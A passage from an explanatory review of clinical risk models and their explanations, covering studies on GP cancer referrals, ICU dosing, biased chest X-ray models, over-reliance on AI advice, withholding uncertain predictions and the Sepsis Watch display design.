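British researchers have studied the effect of a risk score alone and then of adding a chart. In England, general practitioners (GPs) can refer a patient with suspected cancer to a specialist through an urgent pathway with a two-week target. National guidelines set the referral threshold at a 3% risk of cancer. QCancer is a regression model that estimates this risk from a patient's symptoms and characteristics.

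In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 GPs each read 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. For each case, they estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease and said how likely they were to refer the patient. They then saw QCancer's estimate, without the algorithm's name or any explanation, and could revise both answers.

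The GPs changed their inclination to refer in 26% of cases but reversed their decision in only 3%. The odds that a decision agreed with the 3% risk threshold were 1.45 times as high after they saw the score as before. The score had most effect when a GP had underestimated the risk. Their initial estimates for each case also moved closer to QCancer's over the 20 cases, so they may have learned something about risk from seeing a plain number, as well as getting help with individual patients.

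This is an improvement only if QCancer is right. The patients were fictional, so there were no real diagnoses to check the decisions against. Kostopoulou and colleagues instead called a decision appropriate if it matched QCancer's score and the threshold. Because QCancer supplied both the advice and the standard for judging decisions, a GP who followed the advice was bound to do well.

In the same experiment, a randomly chosen half of the GPs read how other researchers had developed and tested the algorithm and how accurate it was. They ended with a more favourable opinion of it than the other half, but the information had no discernible effect on their referral decisions, so a survey of their opinions alone would have made the information look effective.

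The GPs could have followed the score much more closely than they did, and a good explanation could have helped them do so. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) reviews a consistent finding that people give more weight to their own judgment than to advice. But *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) found that GPs weighed the algorithm and their own estimate equally, which still left room for the algorithm to have more influence.

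In a 2023 follow-up study, Pálfi, Arora and colleagues added a chart of how much each feature weighed in the patient's prediction, based on QCancer's regression coefficients. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* that the chart improved neither the GPs' trust in the algorithm nor their use of it. The two research teams overlap, so this account comes partly from people who ran the study. The result is harder to dismiss than a failure with a complex model would be, because a chart based on a regression's own coefficients is less likely to misdescribe the model.

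Pálfi and colleagues suspected that GPs had trouble understanding the chart. Rago and colleagues tested how well 94 members of the public and 69 medical students understood explanations of QCancer's predictions for cancer of the stomach or gullet. Some explanations were SHAP charts, and others used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that sets one input to its baseline value, leaves the rest unchanged and reports how much the prediction moves.

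In both groups, at least 72% of participants correctly named the most important input, the one with the longest bar, in three or more of their four cases. Participants then chose from four definitions of the percentage beside a bar. For SHAP, the estimated chance of a correct choice was about 32% among the public and 24% among medical students, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet both groups rated their understanding of the SHAP charts above the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale, at 5.6 and 6.2.

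The definitions were hard to tell apart, and the correct one for SHAP was vague. Rago and colleagues accept that the task may have been too difficult, but participants had just read a description of the percentages, which is more help than a nurse gets when an alert arrives. They did no better overall with Occlusion-1. In the published example, its effects for a patient with a 31.9% risk add up to about 108 percentage points, because the method counts the same joint effect in full for each of several inputs. A reader would therefore be wrong to treat those figures as shares of the risk.

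This gap between reading and understanding particularly weakens Brown and colleagues' results, because their participants agreed that they understood the attribution charts but nobody tested whether they did.

### Drug doses in intensive care

Attributions could still help specialists who know the patients and the treatment well. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients with sepsis, choosing a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

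Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, they had only the case description. In the other three, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI system recommended, or those doses with a simple display of the most important inputs. The last two conditions differed only in the explanation.

The recommendation alone shifted the fluid rate by an average of 90 ml an hour from the rate doctors chose without help. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. The AI influenced prescribing, but the explanation did not measurably increase that influence.

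Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The recommendation may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or the display may have been too basic. Doctors making one demanding decision after another may have decided early whether to look at the display. Several doctors commented that the inputs it listed did not seem physiologically plausible.

The study measured influence on clinicians' doses, not the accuracy of those doses, because experts don't agree on the right dose for such patients. It also tested recommendations to act, and when a display already recommends how much fluid to give, a list of inputs adds little. An 11% risk of deterioration doesn't identify the cause or the treatment, so a list that directs clinicians to the patient's breathing can add more.

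The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations. On a five-point scale of usefulness, doctors in training gave the explanations 2.2 on average and senior doctors gave them 2.0. In Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study, by contrast, participants who called the explanations helpful had tended to improve more. But that study had only ten participants, asked about helpfulness afterwards, and compared it with accuracy rather than with how closely participants followed the model. A hospital can't tell from a satisfaction survey alone which pattern its own staff would follow.

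Newer studies of dosing don't overturn Nagendran and colleagues' result. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians treated patients in a physical simulation and changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. This confirms that recommendations influence physicians in a more realistic setting, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation.

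*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a better comparison for that purpose. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with the AI's dose alone, and with the AI's dose and an explanation. The researchers measured accuracy against a reference dose that an expert panel had set for each patient. Accuracy improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

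In an experiment by Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), a decision-support system's advice influenced healthcare workers more when it came with an explanation. Hur and colleagues' SHAP chart had a similar effect on blood orders. These results conflict with those of Nagendran and Pálfi, possibly because the tasks and displays differed.

There are also favourable results for accuracy, though none for bar charts of clinical inputs. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanations made non-specialists more accurate but did not help specialists. Rago and colleagues cite a study in which interactive explanations based on example cases increased health professionals' accuracy. Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, by contrast, gave no sign that written explanations helped physicians.

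### The best case for attributions

Vignette studies may underestimate how much attributions can help on a ward, because participants read a short description or a small table that already contained the relevant facts. Brown and colleagues, for example, showed participants 13 of the model's 55 inputs. Highlighting the respiratory rate in a chart saves little effort when the rate is listed a few lines above.

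The surgeon's junior on the phone has a harder task. The hypothetical patient's record may hold hundreds of results, and he has a dozen other patients. A list of three signals could tell him where to look first, even if he would have reached the same conclusion after ten minutes of reading. To detect this benefit, an experiment would have to give clinicians a full electronic record, show half of them the prediction alone and the other half the signals too, and measure whether and how quickly they find the problem.

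Explanations appear to add little time. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors took an average of 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 with the recommendation alone. The sonographers took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without. Neither difference was significant. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and no other alerts interrupted them.

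Explanations might also help by persuading staff to use a model. Kostopoulou and colleagues note that British GPs have had access to cancer risk calculators for almost a decade but seldom use them. If a chart made clinicians willing to consult a good model, patients could benefit even if the chart did not improve any individual decision. So far the evidence for this is weak. The chart in the follow-up study did not increase GPs' use of the algorithm. The sonographers were less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning in their own practice at the end of their study than at the start.

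The case for attributions is strongest for developers, who can use them to find faults in the model. An attribution only has to give developers a reason to suspect a fault, because they have more time than nurses and can investigate by comparing thousands of patients and rerunning the model. A nurse who sees one odd attribution can't check whether it reflects a fault in the model or something unusual about her patient.

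Suppose the invented patient's hospital changes the unit in which its laboratory reports creatinine. The new numbers are about 88 times as large, and nobody tells the model's developers. The average size of creatinine's attribution jumps from 0.3 to 6 percentage points. A developer who monitors these averages can see the jump the next morning, convert the values back to the old unit and rerun the model to confirm the cause. Monitoring the creatinine values would also reveal the change, but the attributions add an estimate of how much the change has distorted the predictions, which helps the developer decide what to fix first.

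Clinicians can contribute to this work by pointing out inputs that look implausible, as Nagendran and colleagues' participants did, so that developers can investigate them. Such an input may reflect a real pattern that doctors don't usually notice, or a fault like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. A clinician at the bedside can't easily tell which it is, but someone with the data can look for the missing cause, remove the input or test the model on other patients.

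There is little direct evidence on how well people use explanations to improve a model. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 50 were about supporting decisions and only three were about improving a model. All three came from one line of research, in which physical therapists gave feedback on the features used by a system that assesses rehabilitation exercises. In another study, health experts inspected a readable model and could remove risk functions that looked wrong. These counts probably understate how often developers use explanations this way, because developers also find faults in everyday work without running a user study.

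Attributions can also fail to reveal a model's faults. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reveal that a model relied on spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data unrelated to the disease. Developers therefore still have to test a model whose listed signals look sensible on patients from another hospital or period, where such patterns may no longer hold.

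## What happens when the model or its explanation is wrong

If developers miss a fault in a risk model, the clinician reading the alert is the last person who can catch it. The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of AI models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023). This assumes that clinicians will distrust a prediction when they see a bad reason for it. But they may mistake a bad reason for a good one, and either the prediction or its explanation can be wrong when the other is right.

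### Four combinations of prediction and explanation

In this section, a prediction is wrong if it is far from the patient's actual risk, and an explanation is faulty if it misreports what the model computed.

Suppose another patient is recovering well and breathes 16 times a minute, but someone enters his rate as 61. The model gives him a 15% risk, when it would have given him 1% with the correct rate.

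| Prediction | Explanation | Example | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Her 11%, with respiratory rate and oxygen listed | See her soon and check her breathing first |
| Right | Faulty | Her 11%, with potassium listed | See her anyway and ignore the list |
| Wrong | Sound | His 15%, with "respiratory rate 61" listed | Notice the typing error and disregard the score |
| Wrong | Faulty | His 15%, with age and heart rate listed | Doubt the score, although the list hides the typing error |

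The typing error is easy to catch, because a nurse can compare 61 with the man in front of her. But if the predictions are too high because the hospital has few intensive care beds, a sound explanation will list a patient's real respiratory rate and oxygen need, and nothing on the list will look wrong. Brankovic and colleagues also note in their checklist, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap.

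An explanation can make every prediction more convincing, including the wrong ones, which leads to over-reliance, or following the model when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures how often 46 physicians followed correct and wrong advice from a language model. When the advice had no citation, physicians who had first answered wrongly adopted correct advice 34% of the time, and physicians who had first answered correctly switched to wrong advice 8% of the time. When the advice had a citation, these figures were 77% and 65%. The gap between following correct and wrong advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12.

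The citation may not explain the whole change, because advice with a citation may have differed from the rest in other ways. The physicians were also more accurate overall with the language model (82.6%) than without it (70.8%). Still, a hospital that measured only how often staff adopted correct advice would have seen a large benefit without knowing how often they adopted incorrect advice.

### Sound explanations of biased predictions

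Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at Michigan tested whether a sound explanation would help clinicians spot a biased model. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read cases of acute respiratory failure and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. The participants saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

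The researchers also showed about half of the participants, chosen at random, a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the map highlighted bone, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs, so it correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
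|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with the maps to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have made the loss slightly worse or recovered almost two thirds of it.

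Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, so many may not have known what to look for. The researchers also suggested that text might work better than images. A bar labelled "age 82" would be easier to read than a coloured spine. But pneumonia is more common in old people, so a clinician might accept age as a good reason and miss how heavily the model relied on it.

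*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) did use named features. Its 220 participants, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios had no advice. The other 12 had a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model, but the researchers had made eight of these good and four bad. For each patient, experts had scored a poor choice of drug 0, a fair one 0.5 and the best 1.

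| Advice | Average score of the drug chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Good recommendations, all versions | 0.384 |
| Bad recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Bad recommendation, statement that it used diagnosis codes | 0.311 |
| Bad recommendation, four features of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Bad recommendation, relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

The bad recommendation with four features had the lowest score and was the only version of it that scored significantly below no advice. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. Their results show that the features did not protect clinicians, but the gap between 0.262 and 0.298 is small and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so it doesn't establish that the features did extra harm. Participants' confidence hardly changed between good and bad advice.

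Participants who were more familiar with machine learning made slightly worse choices and were more confident. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar. Two thirds of the recommendations were good, so someone who rejected nearly all of them lost more good advice than bad.

Newer papers report similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without a written explanation and 37.7% with one, not a significant difference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

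*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs, found weak evidence that explanations can help when a model is wrong. Wrong predictions lowered users' confidence by 0.154 points with an explanation and 0.056 without, while right predictions raised it by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without. This effect would be useful, but the uncertainty was large and the study needs repeating with more people.

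### Whether clinicians learn from outcomes

Staff who use a model for months might discover its faults by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were uninformative because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

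| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

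In both experiments, physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and judged the drug more effective for them. In the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked.

The physicians acted on the labels, which changed the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. In the "barely sensitive" group, the average physician treated about 17 patients and left 13 untreated, and the average rating of the drug was almost exactly right. But a fairer comparison wasn't enough to produce an accurate rating in the second experiment. Physicians treated about 11 "barely sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and still gave the drug an average rating of 47 even though both sets of patients recovered at the same rate.

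Something similar could happen on a ward. Staff visit patients with high scores, most of these patients then stay well, and staff can easily credit the alert and the visit. Patients with low scores get fewer visits, so staff learn less about how a visit would have affected these patients.

Vinas and colleagues discuss the possibility that the physicians were sensible to defer to the labels. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, received no other information about the patients, and may have assumed that someone had validated the system. This defends their first treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments used no explanations, so they can't show whether a list of reasons would have helped, but they suggest that experience alone is an unreliable way to find out that a model is wrong.

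### A faulty explanation of a good prediction

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when the explanation is wrong. The eight clinicians, four junior and four senior, saw the same 40 patients in all three rounds, which were at least a week apart.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
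|---|---|---|---|
| Average error against the expert panel's dose, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The AI dose alone reduced the error by 0.13 units, and the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. The total improvement of 0.25 units was significant, but neither reduction was significant by itself. The explanation added no more than the dose did, so these figures don't support He, Ying and colleagues' view that explanations may be indispensable in some settings because the dose alone contributed little. Everyone also completed the rounds in the same order, so part of the gain may come from seeing the cases again. Confidence rose significantly with the AI dose and again with the explanation, including among senior clinicians, whose accuracy hardly changed.

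For ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation, so that each input appeared with another input's contribution. Experts checked that none of the resulting items described a rare but plausible situation, and nobody warned the clinicians. The AI's help became less beneficial and sometimes harmful, especially for junior clinicians.

This test was very small. Eight clinicians each judged ten cases, giving 80 decisions, and the finding about juniors depends on four people. The measure of benefit also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a doctor who kept a good dose but reasonably felt less sure after reading a nonsensical explanation would count as having benefited less. The result suggests that a bad explanation can make good advice less useful, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

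### Making explanations agree with medicine

He, Ying and colleagues wanted to prevent implausible explanations, so they built medical rules into the method that produces them. The method is a relative of SHAP that gives contributions to pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Like LIME, it fits a regression to the model's outputs for altered copies of the patient's record and uses the coefficients as the explanation. Normally it looks for the coefficients that match the model best. The new version minimises a sum instead:

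mismatch with the model + Σ λₖ × violation of rule k

Each λ sets how much a rule counts. The five groups of rules cover changes in blood glucose, changes in other diabetes drugs, which glucose readings are relevant to a dose, missing records, and combinations of glucose and insulin.

Three specialists judged explanations for 40 cases without knowing which version they were reading. They named the three most important inputs for each prediction, and the explanation's top ten included 58.6% of these without the rules and 80.6% with them. The share of items with the correct input, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The specialists judged correctness by medical guidance and their own expertise, so both figures measure how plausible the explanations are, not how well they match the model.

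In the study's example, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. Medically, this combination is a reason to raise the dose. The original explanation gave it a negative contribution, and the rules changed it to positive. This corrected a bad explanation if the combination had led the model to raise the dose, but hid a dangerous error in the model if the combination had led it to lower the dose.

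A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the model lowers the dose by 0.6 units because of this combination, and a is the contribution shown to the clinician. The software minimises (a + 0.6)² plus λ times the size of any negative value of a. For negative values, the minimum is at:

a = −0.6 + λ/2

With λ = 0, the explanation shows the true −0.6. With λ = 0.4, it shows −0.4, and once λ reaches 1.2, it shows nothing. The model still lowers the dose by 0.6 units in every case, but as λ rises, the explanation gives the clinician less reason to object.

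The rule about missing records limits how much the explanation emphasizes them. Yet models do learn from missing results, as the pneumonia model did from kidney tests that nobody had ordered. Abgrall and colleagues argue that explanations can help people find such patterns, citing the priest's visit that predicted death. A rule against medically implausible signals would have left that visit out of the explanation.

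These rules are defensible when several explanations match the model almost equally well, as can happen when correlated inputs make attributions unstable. Choosing the explanation that makes most sense to doctors then sacrifices little faithfulness. The software could check whether this applies by recording the mismatch between the explanation and the model with and without the rules. If the rules barely change the mismatch, the plausible explanation is a fair choice. If they increase it sharply, they contradict the model, and the case should go to the developers. The developers could also make faithful explanations plausible by imposing the rules on the model itself, for example by retraining it so that rising glucose can't lower the recommended dose.

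### Why clinicians miss the fault

Clinicians can overlook an explanation even when they have time to read it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians examined a mannequin with simulated sepsis, chose drug doses, and then saw an AI recommendation with several kinds of explanation. They were under no time pressure, and the researchers could track the gaze of 19 of them. These physicians glanced at dangerous recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have judged a dose by whether it looked right, not by examining the reasons for it.

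That works if the clinician already has a firm view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

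*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that less experienced clinicians can also gain the most from good advice. If a ward tried to avoid the problem by showing the model only to senior staff, it would withhold help from the people most likely to need it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. Many physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* preferred to work this way. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, physicians who received written explanations deferred less to the model if they had made their own diagnosis first.

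Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such benefit. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% on the following sets of ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

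Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the last set, participants who decided before seeing the AI did worse than the others, at 52% compared with 65%. Their initial answers had not become less accurate, so they were switching from correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in those initial answers had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

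A complete failure this fast is unlikely on a ward, and the researchers also mismatched sound and picture in the last set, which may have confused people. The physicians in the sepsis simulation also decided before seeing the advice, and they would have stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations, compared with 29% of the safe ones. But the dangerous doses were extreme, and no group saw the advice first, so deciding first may not explain the result. It may help when a clinician has good grounds for her view, but not when she is easily persuaded to doubt it.

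Deciding before seeing the model's output is also hard when the model sends an alert. By the time the invented patient's nurse learns that there is something to decide, she already knows from the alert that the model has rated the patient as high risk. Deciding first would suit a planned ward round better, because the team could rank its patients before opening the model's list.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

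Another option is to hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) found in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* that having a model read chest X-rays and leave the uncertain ones to physicians could work better than using either alone. Such calculations usually assume that when no prediction is shown, clinicians decide as they would without the model.

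Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians who made treatment decisions for written cases of acute respiratory failure. One group saw the model's wrong predictions. The other group instead saw a message that the model left the decision to the clinician.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
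|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought needless treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone in that group had first confirmed that it didn't mean this. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

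A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, and a hospital doesn't have these in advance. On the invented patient's ward, a nurse might mistake a missing score for a low one. "No estimate, blood results missing" is better than a blank space, but the experiment suggests that even a clear message may not be enough.

### Warnings, practice and checks by the hospital

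Warnings take little effort to add, and some evidence supports them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Those who had been warned about possible errors adopted less of its bias. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) go further and propose letting clinicians practise on selected cases that show a tool's strengths and weaknesses, though they call the details an open question. On the invented patient's ward, the practice cases could include the man with a respiratory rate of 61.

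A warning is too strong if it makes clinicians reject good advice as well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI made the best choice in only 47.1% of decisions about difficult cases, so their own judgment was not a safe default. Clinicians who doubt the advice may do better to ask a colleague. In the sepsis simulation, the share of dangerous recommendations that physicians stopped or referred to a senior colleague rose from 83% to 92%, though the rise was not quite statistically significant.

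Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting faults, because they can monitor far more cases than a physician treating patients under time pressure. A hospital can compare predictions with outcomes for everyone on its wards, including patients who triggered no alert. It can also catch some errors before they reach a clinician, for example by having the software ask for confirmation when someone enters a respiratory rate of 61, before it calculates a score.

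## What to show first and what to put behind a click

A layered display shows a little at first and the rest on request. An alert about the invented patient might open with "Respiratory rate 18 to 26 (usual 12 to 20). Now on 4 litres of oxygen", and the nurse would tap that line to see the 11% and the bar chart. The insulin tool that He, Ying and colleagues tested had a similar button, labelled "Expand explanation".

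The bar chart is the easiest element to move behind a click. Most of Brown and colleagues' participants wanted only the top few inputs, and experiments have not consistently shown that such charts improve decisions. The probability is harder to place. Showing it first takes up almost no space and gives the size of her risk, which the sentence about her breathing doesn't. But clinicians can misread a probability, and some hospitals have decided not to show one.

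### Why a hospital might hide the number

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, the system estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, an abnormal response to infection that can cause organ failure. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes its screen, a tablet application with a coloured card for each patient. Yellow, orange and red stand for low, medium and high predicted risk, and black means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. The designers replaced a continuous risk value with these colours to make the screen easier to read.

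Colours make scanning quick. Someone looking through 40 patients can spot a red card faster than the largest of 40 percentages. Colour saves much less time on a single alert, because "11%" is as short as "red". The nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed liked the colours, but three of the eight had helped develop the system.

Hiding the number also avoids false precision. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that Sepsis Watch turned a patient's card red when the score passed 60%, but the positive predictive value at that threshold was 20%, meaning that only about one in five flagged patients was a true case. If the score were a calibrated probability, and both figures counted the same events, at least three in five would have been. A nurse who saw "60%" would therefore have greatly overestimated the risk. The hospital could have recalibrated the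 score instead of hiding it, but a colour is safer until that is done.

Even a calibrated risk estimate of 11% looks more exact than it is. Rounding it to "about 1 in 10" is a less drastic fix than removing the number.

Leaving out the probability may also keep attention on the patient. A nurse can check a respiratory rate at the bedside, but not an 11% risk. If she compares 11% with 100%, the risk may seem low and she may decide not to go. This argument is strongest for clinicians who are near the patient. The Sepsis Watch nurses monitor the emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital, so after looking at the card they turn to the patient's record.

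Sendak and colleagues compare risk models with laboratory tests. Doctors use blood results without knowing exactly how the laboratory produced them, because they know how accurate the tests are and regulation keeps them reliable. This is a good reason to leave out the bar chart, but it doesn't justify hiding the probability. Laboratories report potassium as a number next to its normal range, and the closest equivalent for the invented patient is "11%, ward average 2%".

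### What a colour leaves out

When a nurse sees a red card, someone else has already decided how much risk is worth her attention, and that decision may depend on staffing as well as the patient. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explain that the Sepsis Watch team set its thresholds by weighing positive predictive value against the number of alerts. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. This was sensible planning, but it means that a patient's card could be orange partly because the hospital had one nurse for the job instead of two, and the nurse can't tell that from the colour.

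Patients with very different risks can also share a colour. Suppose the invented patient, at 11%, and a man at 60% both turn red, and the surgeon's junior can see only one of them immediately. If the benefit of a prompt visit is proportional to the risk, seeing the man first is worth 0.60 units and seeing the invented patient first is worth 0.11. A junior who had only the colours to go on would have to choose at random, which would be worth 0.355 units on average, 41% less than seeing the man first. More colours would reduce this loss, but a screen with ten colours would be no easier to read than a number.

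Hiding the probabilities probably doesn't make poor calibration much harder to detect, because individual users can rarely judge calibration from the numbers, and the hospital can check stored predictions whatever the screen shows. Visible numbers would help more with a sudden fault. If a software update raised most patients' estimates from about 2% to about 8%, staff who saw the numbers every day might well ask what had happened, while staff who saw only cards that turn red at 10% might notice little change.

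### Whether anyone clicks

Hiding the number behind a click would matter less if staff regularly clicked through to it. However, Sendak and colleagues write that explanations may be retrievable but are "not often used in routine clinical practice", though they give no figure.

Hospitals do measure how often staff respond to the alert itself, and the rates vary widely. An earlier alert at Duke appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic Sepsis Model alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

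COMPOSER is a sepsis model that sends alerts to emergency nurses at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses closed only about 5.9% of its alerts without acknowledging them. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, so opening every one added little work.

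The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins, provides the figure closest to a click rate. Clinicians respond to a TREWS alert by entering an evaluation on the system's own page. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, they did this for 89% of 31,591 alerts at five hospitals, and for 53% within an hour. This suggests that staff will go to a second screen when their work requires it, though the figures don't show whether they read anything else there. A hospital that wants nurses to see the 11% could therefore put it on the page where they record their bedside findings, instead of behind an optional link.

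Another weakness of an optional link is that people tend to open it when they already have doubts. A warning meant to create doubt therefore has to be on the first screen, such as a note that several blood results are missing or that the patient is unlike those on whom the developers tested the model. The values behind the alert have to be there too. In the earlier example of a typing error, a nurse who sees "respiratory rate 61" can spot the mistake at a glance. Even people who have doubts don't always look at the explanation, as the eye tracking in the simulated sepsis study showed.

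### Who reads the first screen

When a card in Sepsis Watch is red or black, the rapid response nurse reviews the patient's record and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat for sepsis. The physician never sees the application. The nurse first tells the physician that the patient is at high risk, usually with a few facts from the record, and the physician can ask the nurse for more detail.

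Physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that a nurse's call about a Sepsis Watch score got their attention immediately, while they were more likely to ignore a computer alert. But some also asked the nurse why the system rated a patient as high risk when the patient didn't look septic. She couldn't answer because Sepsis Watch doesn't explain its scores on any screen. The Sepsis Watch team had given interpretability a low priority because sepsis has many causes and the treatment protocol is largely the same for all of them. That reasoning applies less well to general deterioration, where a clot in the lung and a leaking bowel need different treatment.

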